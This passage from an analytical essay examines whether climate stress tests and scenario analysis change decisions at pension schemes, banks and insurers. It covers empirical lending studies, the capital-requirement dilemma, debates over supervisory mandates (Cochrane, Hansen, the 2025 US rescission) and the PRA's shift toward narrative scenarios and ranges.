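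Official reviews don't settle whether the exercise changes decisions either. The Pensions Regulator gave schemes feedback in its *Review of climate-related disclosures* (2023) and again a year later, when it looked at 30 schemes. It worked from a selection of published reports, and a report can describe a decision without showing what the trustees would have done otherwise. Pinsent Masons (2023) reports that, after the actuaries and Carbon Tracker criticised the models, the regulator urged trustees to make sure their scenario analysis was accurate. The regulator's *Climate adaptation report 2025* (2025) describes a newer project to measure what percentage of climate reports show an understanding of the issues and challenges of scenario analysis. That percentage would be useful, but the method is of the kind Power describes, because the regulator can't observe what trustees think and assesses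 what they write instead.

The government originally planned to review the rules in 2023, according to its *Impact Assessment on climate change risk*. In June 2025, the government was still promising a review (Abdi, 2025, *Govt to review pension climate reporting and proposes new sustainability rules*).

Consultants have filled some of the gap, though they also sell advice to pension schemes. Stapleton reports in *DWP urged to adapt TCFD regs* that in October 2023 LCP asked the government to change the rules so that they would do more to help trustees manage and reduce climate risk in practice. XPS Group's *Analysis of climate risk reporting across UK pension schemes* (2026) examined 49 schemes with £420 billion between them and found that 76% had a net-zero target. But trustees can adopt a target because members want one or because other schemes have one, without looking at a scenario. Most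 boards quite plausibly filed their analysis and did nothing more with it, but nobody has published evidence to prove it.

### Where European banks started

The evidence on banks is better. The ECB's 2022 test covered 104 banks, although only 41 had to estimate losses. Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking* reports that about 60% had no framework for climate stress testing and that just 20% considered climate risk when granting loans. The ECB graded one bank green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022* (2022). This consultancy summary lists the failure to integrate climate risk among the main problems.

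Berman DeMenno (2022), in *Environmental sustainability and financial stability*, compared British and American practice and concluded that the benefits of climate stress testing were "largely unrealized". That was fair at the time, but most exercises were new, and a bank that had no framework in early 2022 could hardly have been using its results.

The industry says things have changed since then. *Climate risk stress testing* (2023), by Oliver Wyman and the European bank lobby group AFME, reports that 87% of surveyed AFME members planned to run internal climate stress tests every year. But the insurer in the invented example could also run its model every year without changing any decisions. This is why the Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to show how they use the results.

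### Did tested banks lend differently?

A supervisor can't tell from one bank's report what the bank would have done without the exercise, but researchers can compare banks that took part with banks that didn't, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose tested banks cut their lending to cement makers by 8% after the test, while similar untested banks cut theirs by 5% over the same period. Researchers would attribute the extra three percentage points to the test, assuming both groups would otherwise have cut lending by the same percentage.

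Four studies of this kind cover the European exercises:

- Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, usually to large companies.
- Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, looked at what banks disclose and at what their borrowers owe.
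- De Cicco (2025) used data on individual loans in the euro area.
- de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, used the same kind of data to study the price of new loans.

Loan prices appear here as spreads, the interest a bank charges above a benchmark rate. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Study | Exercise | Sample | Main result |
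|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | French pilot, 2020–21 | Nine participating banking groups and other lenders | Lending to high emitters rose 38%, at spreads about 16 basis points higher |
| Bischof and colleagues | British, French and EU exercises from 2019 | 55 tested and 175 untested banks; 66,669 borrowers | Much more disclosure; no average effect on borrowers' loans |
| De Cicco | ECB test, 2022 | Tested and untested euro-area banks | Less credit to high-emission industries, significant only at the banks that did best in the test |
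| de Bandt and colleagues | ECB test, 2022 | 2.2 million observations of new loans | No significant average change in how emissions affect spreads |

The studies found that high emitters got more credit in France but less in the euro area as a whole. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because either change could be a sensible use of the exercise's results. A bank that understands a steelmaker's risks better may lend it more at a higher price, or may decide to lend less. The studies also cover different borrowers. Large companies dominate the market for syndicated loans, while De Cicco found that smaller firms lost the most credit.

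The average effect on loan prices is small even where it exists. De Bandt and colleagues compared the two years before October 2021, when banks received the ECB's detailed method, with the two years after. Among new borrowers at tested banks, an increase of one standard deviation in carbon intensity (emissions per euro of turnover) was associated with spreads about 10 basis points higher. In their data, that is roughly an eightfold difference in intensity, and it would add about €1,000 a year to the cost of a €1 million loan. The average spread on such a loan costs about €29,500 a year.

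The overall average is close to zero because, in the main analysis, two changes offset each other. Tested banks shifted new credit away from their more carbon-intensive existing customers, which lowered the measured link between emissions and spreads. They also charged more for emissions in relationships that began or ended around the test, which raised it. They barely repriced loans to continuing customers. The pricing effect is the safer finding because it shrank but remained when the researchers allowed for the earlier French exercise, while the shift among existing customers fell to about zero.

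The emissions measure could also hide some of the banks' response. Few small firms publish their emissions, so the researchers estimated each firm's emissions from its country, industry, size and turnover. If a bank learned to tell a clean cement maker from a dirty one of the same size, the estimates would not show it.

### Which banks responded

Bischof and colleagues examined something close to Power's idea of decoupling. They counted how many of 35 items from the ECB's disclosure expectations each bank published. Tested banks added about 12 items, twice as many as untested banks. But the average borrower's loans didn't change, so the exercise looks like a ritual.

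About half of the tested banks accounted for all of the extra disclosure, and the other half improved no more than untested banks did. The most carbon-intensive borrowers reduced their long-term loans and then grew more slowly, but only at the banks that disclosed more. Most of these banks already had a record of commitment on climate, faced pressure from investors, or had more climate risk on their books.

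De Cicco's result fits this pattern, since only the best performers in the ECB's test cut their lending significantly. The French result fits it too, since banks with more institutional investors responded more strongly. These results suggest the exercises helped willing banks do more but changed little at many reluctant ones.

The lending result from Bischof and colleagues is still fairly weak evidence that testing banks had no effect on their lending. More than 62,000 of the borrowers in the study had a tested bank as a lender, which left few borrowers without one for comparison. The researchers also had to infer the loans from the borrowers' own accounts.

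A larger problem for all the research on the ECB's test is that the tested banks were under other supervisory pressure at the same time. The ECB directly supervises the large banks it tested and leaves most small ones to national authorities. De Bandt and colleagues note that it also asked some of the large banks to assess themselves in 2021, sent them individual feedback, reviewed their practices in 2022, found substantial deficiencies and set deadlines running to the end of 2024. The researchers control for these measures, but the effect of the test is still hard to separate from theirs.

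The lending decisions of large and small banks may also have been diverging before the test. Schoenauer and Kuntz (2026) studied German loans after October 2018, when the NGFS declared that climate risks are financial risks. Large and private banks began to treat loans to carbon-intensive firms as riskier. Savings and cooperative banks lent more to such firms without changing their risk assessments. Many of the small banks in the comparison groups are savings or cooperative banks.

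Even if the 2022 test did cause the changes, that doesn't show that banks used the loss figures. Some of the tested banks only answered a questionnaire and supplied data on their exposures, while the others also modelled their losses. De Bandt and colleagues found that the modelling added little to the effect on lending. Having to collect data and answer a supervisor's questions seems to have mattered more than calculating the loss. If so, the exercise was more than a formality, and part of the compliance objection fails, but defenders of exact figures also lose one of their better arguments.

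Colonisation is harder to detect, but there is slight evidence of it. De Bandt and colleagues cite a study by Maria Alessia Aiello, who found that banks moved credit towards firms with low emissions and largely ignored high emitters' promises to cut theirs. Banks have good reason to distrust such promises, but a bank that ignores even the credible ones will refuse credit to the steelmaker with the new furnaces.

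### The dilemma over capital

The obvious way to make banks take the figures seriously is to base their capital requirements on them, but imprecision would then cost money.

Take two banks with identical portfolios of £10 billion in business loans, and suppose the supervisor makes each hold extra capital equal to its estimated climate loss. One bank's model gives £20 million and the other's gives £160 million, which were the two ends of the range for the invented bank at the start. The second bank must hold £140 million more. If capital costs it ten percentage points a year more than other funding, the difference is

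£140 million × 0.10 = £14 million a year,

or 14 basis points on its loans. That is about as large as the effects on spreads that researchers found after the real exercises, and it comes entirely from the choice of model. The second bank has to charge more or earn less, so borrowers drift to the first. Vendors soon learn which models sell. The rule was meant to reward low risk, but it rewards low estimates.

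A supervisor can prevent this by imposing one model on every bank, but then the model's errors affect them all. If supervisors had tied capital requirements to the NGFS damage function, the requirements could have jumped in November 2024 because of a paper that was retracted 13 months later.

Supervisors can instead attach no consequences to the figures. Fuchs and colleagues note that the French pilot "cannot be failed", because it led to no capital charges and no published results for individual banks. A manager with a limited budget will reasonably spend it on exercises that a bank can fail.

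This side of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because some banks responded to exercises that didn't affect their capital requirements. They had other reasons to respond, such as pressure from investors and the prospect of further scrutiny. The ECB can also penalize banks without relying on the loss figure. It warned banks that if they persistently failed to meet its expectations for managing climate risk, it could impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a bank complies. De Bandt and colleagues report that it has since imposed them on one bank.

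Penalties of this kind avoid punishing a bank for an uncertain estimate. But the supervisor has to judge whether the bank's process is good enough, and a well-organised compliance department can produce a good process on paper without changing how the bank lends. The approach works only if the supervisor also looks at a sample of loans and asks why the bank made them.

### The debate on climate capital up to 2026

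In September 2026 an updated NGFS guide suggested ways to tie banks' capital requirements to climate risk. De Meulemeester reports that a supervisor could require an additional capital buffer when a bank's lending to high-emitting sectors passes a set threshold, and that banks with many mortgages in flood-prone areas could face higher requirements. One of the officials responsible called the guide a "supervisory roadmap" and said it was not a uniform template. Campaign groups had already asked for such buffers, but no blanket climate buffer existed anywhere when the guide came out.

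A threshold partly avoids the dilemma, because the supervisor only needs to know how much a bank lends to steel or coal, which is far easier to establish than its losses in 2050. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the size of the buffer, and no model can derive either exactly, but everyone can see that these choices are judgements. The main drawback is that a threshold is crude, since it would treat a steelmaker with new furnaces the same as one with old ones.

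Brazil's environmental capital requirements offer some evidence on what happens when capital is at stake. De Bandt and colleagues cite a study by Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega, who found that large banks cut their credit to environmentally exposed sectors and smaller banks made up part of the difference. The sectors' output and emissions didn't change significantly. So capital rules can change decisions at the banks they bind, but some of the risk moves to other lenders, and a supervisor has to ask whether those lenders are better able to bear it.

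Another objection comes from theoretical work by the economists Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, which Fuchs and colleagues cite. Oehmke and Opp argue that higher capital requirements for carbon-intensive loans may crowd out lending to green borrowers. If the carbon-intensive loans remain more profitable, a bank with limited capital will keep them and cut other lending. Oehmke and Opp think such requirements can help banks manage transition risk but are worse than a carbon tax at reducing emissions. Managing transition risk should matter more to a prudential supervisor than reducing emissions.

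Climate already affects capital at some banks without any special rule. Schoenauer and Kuntz measured risk weights in Germany. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts towards a bank's capital requirement. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its weighted loans, a €1 million loan needs €40,000 of capital at a risk weight of 50% and €48,000 at 60%. The large and private banks that raised these weights for carbon-intensive firms therefore had to hold more capital for the same loan. The savings and cooperative banks did not raise them, although they were expanding their lending to such firms. This route is easy to miss in a public debate about whether figures should ever affect capital, and it gives the supervisor less chance to see which climate assumptions a bank has used.

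### Data and skills as a result

Defenders of the exercises reply that the skills and data they produce are themselves the result. *Climate stress tests* (2023), a study of the French and ECB exercises by the French research institute I4CE, describes their major benefit as mobilising participants. On this view, it is unfair to ask which loans a bank refused in the first year, because banks first had to find out where their borrowers' buildings were.

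Fuchs and colleagues read the transcripts of banks' calls with investors and found that participants in the French pilot talked more about climate scenarios and borrowers' emissions, and reported more contact with borrowers about transition risk. This shows that the banks paid attention to the subject and probably learned something new. But people also learn to talk about whatever their supervisor cares about, so transcripts can't fully distinguish banks that learned something from banks that only said what was expected.

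The best-performing banks changed their lending, which would also support the reply if their skill led to the change. But they may have been skilled and willing to act before the test began. A fairer check would follow the banks that scored red or amber in 2022. The case for skills would be much stronger if those that improved their data then began to lend or price differently, while those that didn't improve made no such change.

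Supervisors could also repeat their own questions. In 2022, about one bank in five considered climate risk when granting loans. If that share rises a lot and supervisors can find the reasoning in individual loan files, the exercises have probably been useful. Similarly, banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot often didn't know whether their borrowers had flood insurance, and a second exercise would quickly show whether they had found out.

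The reply would be hard to defend if the same banks reported the same gaps in a third exercise, or if a bank could no longer answer the exercise's questions whenever it changed vendor. It would also weaken the reply if tested banks did no better than similar untested ones after a real flood. Floods hit mortgaged houses every year, so that comparison doesn't have to wait until 2050.

The simplest test of whether a scenario exercise can change decisions doesn't require waiting for a flood. Before a bank runs a scenario, its supervisor can ask the board to write down which results would make it change a lending limit, a price or an insurance requirement. If no result would, the bank has conceded that it is running the exercise only for compliance.

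## Do prudential mandates cover climate scenarios?

Legislatures give supervisors limited powers, and some critics argue that climate scenarios fall outside those powers, however well banks use the results. A bank's board might refuse to answer its supervisor's questions about climate scenarios on that ground.

Cochrane (2021), in *Testimony on financial regulation and climate change*, put this argument to the US Senate's banking committee. He accepts that climate change is real and needs serious policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

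1. Financial regulators cannot see more than about five years ahead.
2. Over five years, climate change poses no measurable risk to the financial system.
3. Regulators largely ignore other dangers that are bigger and more plausible.
4. Therefore, protecting the financial system is not the real purpose of climate regulation. The purpose is to starve fossil fuels of money and steer it to favoured projects, which regulators have no legal power to do.

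The premises don't strictly prove the conclusion, because a regulator could sincerely overestimate a small risk. But if they are all true, the official reason for climate scenarios looks weak.

### The five-year horizon

Cochrane points out that banks failed in 2008 because of mortgage investments they made in 2006, not because of bets on radio in the 1920s. He expects any trouble in 2100 to come from investments made in 2095. In a later essay, *Climate risk to the financial system* (2021), he extends the horizon to ten years at most.

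American rules give him some support. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, lists the usual time horizons in her *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025). The main stress test covers two years, a bank funding rule covers one year, and a bank liquidity rule covers 30 days.

But firms already have commitments that last much longer. Some of today's mortgages will still be outstanding in 2050, and a life insurer may owe pensions after that. A bank can sell a long loan early, but the price will depend on how buyers then expect the loan to perform. The bank can therefore lose money as soon as next year if investors become more pessimistic about the 2040s.

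Critics of Cochrane replied in Project Syndicate that the scale of the problem should make regulators reconsider how far ahead they look, since keeping warming below 2°C means leaving about 80% of the world's coal in the ground. This is a weak reply to Cochrane, because the importance of a distant danger doesn't make it easier to estimate.

His premise is a good reason to doubt 30-year exercises such as the Bank of England's in 2021. It doesn't apply to the NGFS's short-term scenarios or the ECB's three-year test of carbon prices, which fall within his own horizon. The economics blog Money and Banking takes his objection seriously and suggests monitoring climate-related threats to financial stability with cheap, frequently updated, forward-looking measures, whereas current practice relies on scenarios of 30 to 50 years.

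### Risk to the system and risk to a firm

Cochrane defines "climate" as the range of possible weather and its probabilities, "risk" as the unexpected, and a risk to the financial system as one that could bring down the whole system. To qualify, a change in the weather would have to be so sudden and widespread that losses used up banks' capital and long-term debt and started a run on their short-term debt. He thinks this would take a loss of about 10% of GDP. When a senator at the hearing mentioned $4.5 billion of housing losses from a hurricane in New Jersey, Cochrane answered that no bank had failed.

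He is probably right about the weather over five years, and the small average effects in the Federal Reserve's pilot are consistent with his view. But his definition leaves out much of a prudential supervisor's job. An insurer that mostly covers houses on one stretch of coast could fail after a single bad storm season and leave its policyholders unpaid without disturbing the financial system. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr applies this lower threshold in his *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025), arguing that poor management of climate risks could threaten the safety and soundness of a single institution.

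Cochrane also argues that because everyone knows oil and coal companies will lose value, investors will suffer further losses only if the energy transition comes faster than expected. He expects those losses to fall on shareholders and bondholders, not on short-term lenders who might start a run. He adds that declining industries have never caused a financial crisis. In 1929 and 2000 the trouble came from exciting new industries, so he worries more about a "green bubble".

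The Bank of England thinks some markets may be underpricing climate risks to corporate borrowers (Talbot, 2026). Its December 2025 analysis found that asset prices could move materially if investors suddenly changed their view of either the cost of net zero or future physical damage. Investment funds and other non-banks could then take large losses, and their reactions could make prices fall further. This could happen even if the weather did not change within five years, because it only requires investors to change their expectations.

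People sometimes call such a collapse a climate "Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how crises follow long periods of calm. The Bank's finding shows what could happen in a severe case but not how likely that case is, and Talbot acknowledges significant uncertainty about when and where the risks will appear. In *Climate Minsky Moments*, Kaldorf and Rottner (2025) model an economy in which financial crises can arise from within, and argue that these moments may matter less than expected. Cochrane's claim that there is "no measurable risk" is therefore too strong, but nobody has shown that a climate repricing is likely to bring down the banks.

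### The neglect of other dangers

Cochrane asks why regulators focus on climate rather than on a far deadlier pandemic, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a sovereign debt crisis or a cyberattack that wipes out every account at a large bank. He notes that regulators ran stress tests for years before 2020 without considering a pandemic.

If supervisors neglect cyberattacks, they should study them, but the neglect doesn't make flood losses any smaller. It does matter for how supervisors spend their time, because a mandate can permit climate work without settling how much of it to do. After the American bank failures of spring 2023, Bowman wanted examiners to concentrate on credit, interest rates and liquidity, and feared that climate guidance would distract them. The Bank of England's governor also admits a trade-off. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that other risks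 had moved up the agenda and that the Bank must balance its resources across all of them.

Cochrane's remedy is to make banks hold far more equity capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, so nobody has to predict them. Money and Banking agrees that a financial system able to withstand other shocks is more likely to withstand climate shocks too. This remedy is appealing because it needs no climate model. However, a general increase in capital doesn't reveal which lender has a third of its mortgages on one flood plain, and it makes careful lenders hold extra capital that mainly the careless one needs.

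### Finding losses and steering credit

Cochrane's best evidence about motive is the NGFS's stated goal to "mobilize mainstream finance to support the transition toward a sustainable economy". Banking Dive says the network aims both to mobilise green finance and to develop recommendations for managing climate risk. These tasks need different legal authority. Supervisors do ordinary prudential work when they ask a bank what it would lose if the carbon price tripled, but telling the bank to lend more to wind farms is industrial policy.

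A measure can both protect against financial risk and support government policy. When the Bank of England lends to commercial banks, it takes mortgages as security and values them at a discount, called a haircut. It has increased these haircuts and tightened its criteria. According to Talbot, this protects the Bank from losses caused by floods and energy prices, and also ensures that buy-to-let mortgages meet the government's energy efficiency standards. The efficiency rule makes financial sense if landlords can't let substandard homes, because those homes would lose value. But the rule also helps the government enforce its policy, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

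Cochrane's critics in Project Syndicate make it harder to separate climate policy from financial regulation. They say governments need both and should coordinate them. They also welcome a plan for American financial regulators to develop "the disclosure policies needed to shift to a low-carbon economy". The plan may be good climate policy, but it is close to what Cochrane accuses regulators of doing.

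Still, a mixed motive doesn't make every request improper, just as a vegetarian health inspector can lawfully close a dirty butcher's shop. ESG Today's *U.S. Federal Reserve, FDIC Scrap Climate Risk Management Framework for Banks* points out that the American climate principles of 2023 did not prohibit or discourage banks from serving any customer. But Bowman fears that the new expectations, with their costly data collection, could discourage banks from lending to certain industries.

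A scenario that hurts green firms would be a useful check on a supervisor's purpose, because a supervisor who only wants to find losses should be as interested in it as in one where coal mines close. Cochrane suggests a scenario in which carbon capture or a rival technology succeeds and windmills and electric cars turn out to be terrible investments.

### Hansen's objection to 30-year stress tests

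The economist Lars Peter Hansen, a Nobel laureate who studies decisions under uncertainty, doesn't dispute that climate risk is real. In *Central banking challenges posed by uncertain climate change and natural disasters* (2021), he asks what central banks can usefully do about it. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute lists three dangers. Hasty policies without good models could backfire and damage central banks' reputations. Taking on a broader mission without a clear mandate could cost them their independence. And if the public expects central banks to deal with climate change, elected politicians may put off carbon taxes and research subsidies, which would work better.

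His technical objection is that a 30-year scenario follows a single path, whereas the future could take many paths, and people learn and react. In Chicago Booth's *Should monetary policy include climate policy*, he says that anyone who knew what would happen over 30 years could do "lots of intelligent things", but that such an answer isn't very useful to a regulator.

For example, a bank could lend to a seaside hotel for 20 years, or lend for ten and renew only if climate damage has turned out to be mild.

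| Loan | Profit if damage is mild | Profit if damage is severe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | £20 million | –£30 million |
| 10 years, renewed only if damage is mild | £18 million | £9 million |

The bank picks the 20-year loan if the scenario fixes mild damage from the start, and a ten-year loan if it fixes severe damage. But the bank has to choose before it knows which future it is in. The shorter loan costs it £2 million if damage is mild and saves it £39 million if damage is severe, so the shorter loan is better on average whenever the chance of severe damage is above 2 ÷ 41, or about 5%. The bank therefore has to consider both futures together, but it doesn't need an exact probability.

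Supervisors usually hold balance sheets fixed so that banks can't exploit their knowledge of the scenario's path. That removes the false foresight, but it also removes the chance to learn and adjust that makes the ten-year loan valuable.

Even the 5% threshold is simpler than Hansen would like. In slides for a 2022 conference, *Central Banking Challenges Posed by Uncertain Climate Change*, he distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they don't know how much weight to give each model. He adds misspecification, where a model may be wrong in ways nobody has identified. He wants banks and supervisors to consider all three and to decide how much weight to give best guesses versus bad outcomes.

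Hansen told Reuters in 2021 that central banks had "jumped the gun" on climate stress tests and might have more reputation to lose than elected governments, according to Carrier Management. Four years later, the paper behind the NGFS's damage function was retracted, which is a fair example of what he feared.

Hansen still wants central banks to monitor the financial system's climate exposure, because banks may collectively underestimate the danger. He proposes that regulators, banks and academics start by agreeing on how to measure it. So he and Cochrane disagree about the mandate itself. Hansen considers climate exposure a proper subject for supervisors, but thinks the 30-year stress test is a poor way to study it.

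In *A framework for central banks navigating political uncertainty in the transition* (2025), the research centre CETEx replies to cautious central bankers that inaction is also a choice, with "serious risks of mandate failure". A supervisor who ignored a foreseeable flood loss that later ruined a bank would certainly lose credibility. But CETEx is replying to people who want supervisors to do nothing, and Hansen does not want that.

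### The American retreat

In October 2023 three American regulators issued joint climate principles for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The principles covered governance, limits, strategic planning, risk management, data and scenario analysis.

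The Federal Reserve left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, saying the network's work had broadened into issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate" (Federal Reserve, 2025). It had joined in 2020 and left three days before Donald Trump's inauguration (Cyprus Mail, *Federal Reserve withdraws from global regulatory climate change group*, 2025). *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* (Yung, 2025) reports that the governors voted 5–0 with two abstentions. The FDIC left the following week.

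The OCC abandoned the joint principles on 31 March, calling them "overly burdensome and duplicative" (Reg Report, *OCC reverses course on climate-related principles; large banks no longer must follow*, 2025). All three agencies rescinded them on 16 October, saying that existing standards already require banks to manage all material financial risks, including emerging ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management*, 2025).

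The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January because parts of the network's work lay outside the Fed's mandate. The agencies dropped the principles because they considered them unnecessary, and their argument rests on the premise that banks must already manage material climate losses. Lisa Cook, another governor, wrote in her *Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025) that she still expected large banks to monitor weather-related risks.

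Bowman went further than the official reason, writing that the Federal Reserve's mandates don't extend to climate policymaking and that regulators could use the secrecy of supervision to pursue it. "Good riddance" is the full text of Governor Christopher Waller's *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025).

The case for rescission was thin. In *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, a memo to the governors, Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues (2025) wrote that the principles "may be distracting" banks from material risks, but gave no example of a bank that had been distracted. Barr dissented, complaining that the rescission contained "literally no evidence". Calling the principles duplicative is also in some tension with calling them a heavy burden. If they only repeated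 existing duties, the extra cost should have been mostly paperwork. Bowman's stronger complaint is that the principles called for something new, planning over indefinite horizons.

Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025) reports that critics called the decision politically motivated. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, and Bowman had opposed the principles since 2023. Hansen's worry about independence applies here too, because a central bank can damage its reputation by either taking up or dropping a subject to please a government.

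Roger Pielke defends a view close to the agencies' in *How the Financial System Invented “Climate Risk” Untethered from Climate Science* (2025). He accepts that the climate is changing but argues that there is no new physical "climate risk" separate from the familiar risks of hurricanes and floods, so firms don't need a new apparatus to manage them. The Bank of England also wants firms to treat climate risk like any other. Pielke and the Bank disagree about whether ordinary risk management needs special climate scenarios, and we can't settle that by reading the mandate.

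### The legal basis in Britain and the EU

Central bank mandates are vague, as one contribution to Just Money's *A Symposium on Central Banks & the Climate Crisis* notes. Britain and the EU have dealt with this in different ways.

The Bank of England bases its climate work on the general objectives Parliament has given it, such as keeping firms sound and the financial system stable. The government also asks the Bank's policy committees to "have regard" to its economic policy, which includes the transition to net zero. The committees must take that policy into account while pursuing their main objectives, but they don't have to achieve net zero themselves.

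The net zero request is easier to change than the Bank's main objectives. The Treasury added net zero to the Bank's remits in 2021 and later partly reversed this, according to Just Money. Talbot says that considering climate change "does not rest on a specific mandate", because anything that affects the economy and the financial system matters to a central bank charged with keeping them stable. If he is right, the Bank would still have to ask insurers about floods even if the government dropped net zero.

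Turvey (2025), in *The scope and limitations of central bank mandates and risk management*, considers the British arrangement fragile. The Bank relies on soft law, meaning published expectations that no statute spells out but that firms follow because their supervisor takes them seriously. A political shift could quickly weaken such expectations, as happened in the United States, where the agencies that issued the principles withdrew them two years later. Turvey would write the Bank's approach into statute and treat uncertainty itself as a trigger for proportionate action.

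The EU has gone further towards binding rules. Its Capital Requirements Directive, as amended in 2024, requires banks to manage environmental risks over the short, medium and long term, with a long-term horizon of at least ten years. According to The Brussels Times' *ECB unveils new climate and banking strategies amid pivotal reforms* (2026), the ECB also intends to comply by January 2027 with joint EU guidelines on including environmental, social and governance risks in supervisory stress tests. But in Manila, Frank Elderson of the ECB linked climate and nature risks to the traditional tasks of maintaining sound banks, price stability and financial stability, SunStar reports.

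Elected legislators approved the directive, so the complaint that supervisors have made climate rules without a vote largely does not apply in Europe. But requiring a bank to look ten years ahead does not by itself make the bank better at doing so.

### How much the mandate objection depends on the numbers

"No measurable risk" can mean that people have measured the risk and found it small, or that nobody can measure it. The record of past storms gives Cochrane decent evidence that weather poses little risk to the financial system as a whole over a five-year horizon. Over 30 years, he can claim only that nobody can measure the risk, and an unmeasurable risk may be large. Unreliable damage functions therefore can't show that climate losses fall outside a mandate.

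Bowman relies on the numbers objection more openly. She argues that long-term predictions are too speculative to help a bank manage its risks, so requiring them has little benefit. Better predictions would weaken that argument but not her objection to climate policymaking, because a central bank with a perfect damage function would still have no authority to decide which industries deserve loans.

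Supervisors also need numbers. The American agencies still expect banks to manage all material risks, so an examiner who asks about floods has to show that they could be material. Similarly, Bailey says the Bank of England first establishes whether climate change is relevant to its objectives, then quantifies the effects, and then decides what to do about them.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on how the supervisor will use it. The hypothetical bank with £20 billion of mortgages faced a flood loss of anywhere between £6 million and £1.6 billion if the errors in the estimate moved together. If the bank has £1 billion of capital, a loss at the top of that range would ruin it. That risk justifies requiring the bank to find out which borrowers have flood insurance, which costs little and is useful whatever the true loss. The same range is a poor basis for ordering the bank to stop lending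 in a whole district, because the loss might also be as low as £6 million, and residents would lose access to mortgages either way.

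## Scenario analysis with less quantification: narratives, ranges and reverse stress tests

A rough range or a well-chosen narrative may be enough for some decisions, such as whether a bank should ask its borrowers about flood insurance. In December 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave banks and insurers more freedom to use such methods.

### What the British supervisor changed

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/25* (2025), the April draft of the new expectations, favoured quantitative analysis. Supervisors had found that banks often analysed scenarios qualitatively or by expert judgement. The supervisors thought quantitative approaches "would increase transparency" and give managers useful information.

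The consultation received 59 responses. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that none challenged the case for regulation, but many objected to details or asked for more flexibility.

| Subject | Draft, April 2025 | What respondents said | Final version, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizons | Firms match the horizon and method to the purpose | They wanted to know when narratives would do and which horizons to use | Longer-term analysis should rely more on narratives and less on precise figures |
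| Uncertainty in data | Firms quantify it | This was too prescriptive | Firms understand it |
| Missing data | Firms use suitably conservative proxies (stand-in figures) | They objected to having to be conservative | Firms use appropriate proxies and keep their weaknesses in mind |
| Reverse stress tests | Firms include them in their climate analysis | The tests tell firms little and cost too much | Firms choose reverse stress tests, sensitivity analysis or both |
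| Amount of work | Effort matches exposure to climate risk | Small firms in particular needed to know what this meant in practice | The number and type of exercises should also match exposure |

Some of this is only a change of wording. The draft called complex models "sophisticated", and the final version calls them "mathematically sophisticated" so that a narrative no longer sounds inferior. A small firm must still act on a large exposure, but it may use simple tools if it knows their limits and interprets the results cautiously.

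The Prudential Regulation Authority conceded less on the use of results in decisions. Insurers complained that they set prices over much shorter periods than climate scenarios cover, so the results often don't help with near-term choices. The Authority replied that a risk beyond the planning period can still affect what a firm should do now. The consultancy LCP interprets the final version to mean that firms should use the results to inform strategy and capital even when they are mainly narrative.

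Supervisors can require less quantification without supervising less. The consultancy Milliman (2026) counts 140 paragraphs of expectations in the new text, up from 32 in the 2019 version. Firms also had six months to compare their practice with the new text and write a plan for closing the gaps.

The final version came out on 3 December 2025, the day the Potsdam researchers retracted the paper behind the NGFS damage function. The timing looks like a coincidence, since the consultation closed on 30 July, before the critiques of the paper appeared in *Nature*.

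### Narrative scenarios

A narrative scenario for an insurer on the British coast might begin with two severe storms in one winter. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, double their prices. The insurer raises its premiums, and the customers on higher ground leave for cheaper rivals. Flood Re, a scheme that helps keep home flood cover affordable, ends in 2039 as planned, and nothing replaces it. Mortgage lenders then stop lending on whole streets. At each step, the managers ask what they would do and what they would wish they had done earlier.

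A narrative scenario needs no damage function, and it can include politics, lawsuits and competitors' behaviour, which models usually leave out. In working through one, an insurer's managers may discover that their reinsurance covers only one storm a year. They can check that in the contract today, and it is true regardless of how likely the scenario is.

A story's likelihood is easy to misjudge, though. Every added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. If it has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 17% chance. People also tend to write stories in which they cope. And they can disagree without noticing when a scenario is described in words, because one director may take "a severe storm" to mean a £20 million loss while another thinks of £200 million.

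Firms can deal with that last problem by asking experts to attach figures to the story. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts this as a quantitative tool, but an expert's figures can be as falsely precise as a model's.

### Ranges and margins

Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. It is the simplest way to get a range, but that range can easily be too narrow.

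The hypothetical bank calculated its £100 million flood loss by multiplying four estimates, each of which could have been half or twice as large. Changing one estimate at a time gives losses of only £50 million to £200 million, which leaves out most of the range of £6 million to £1.6 billion that linked errors can produce.

Another approach is to build in a margin by choosing cautious inputs. A bank that doesn't know which borrowers have flood insurance might assume that none do. But the margins in cautious inputs also multiply. If all four inputs are 50% too high, the final loss is about five times what it should be, and a reader can't see where the caution came in. This is a reasonable argument for the supervisor's decision to stop asking for conservative proxies.

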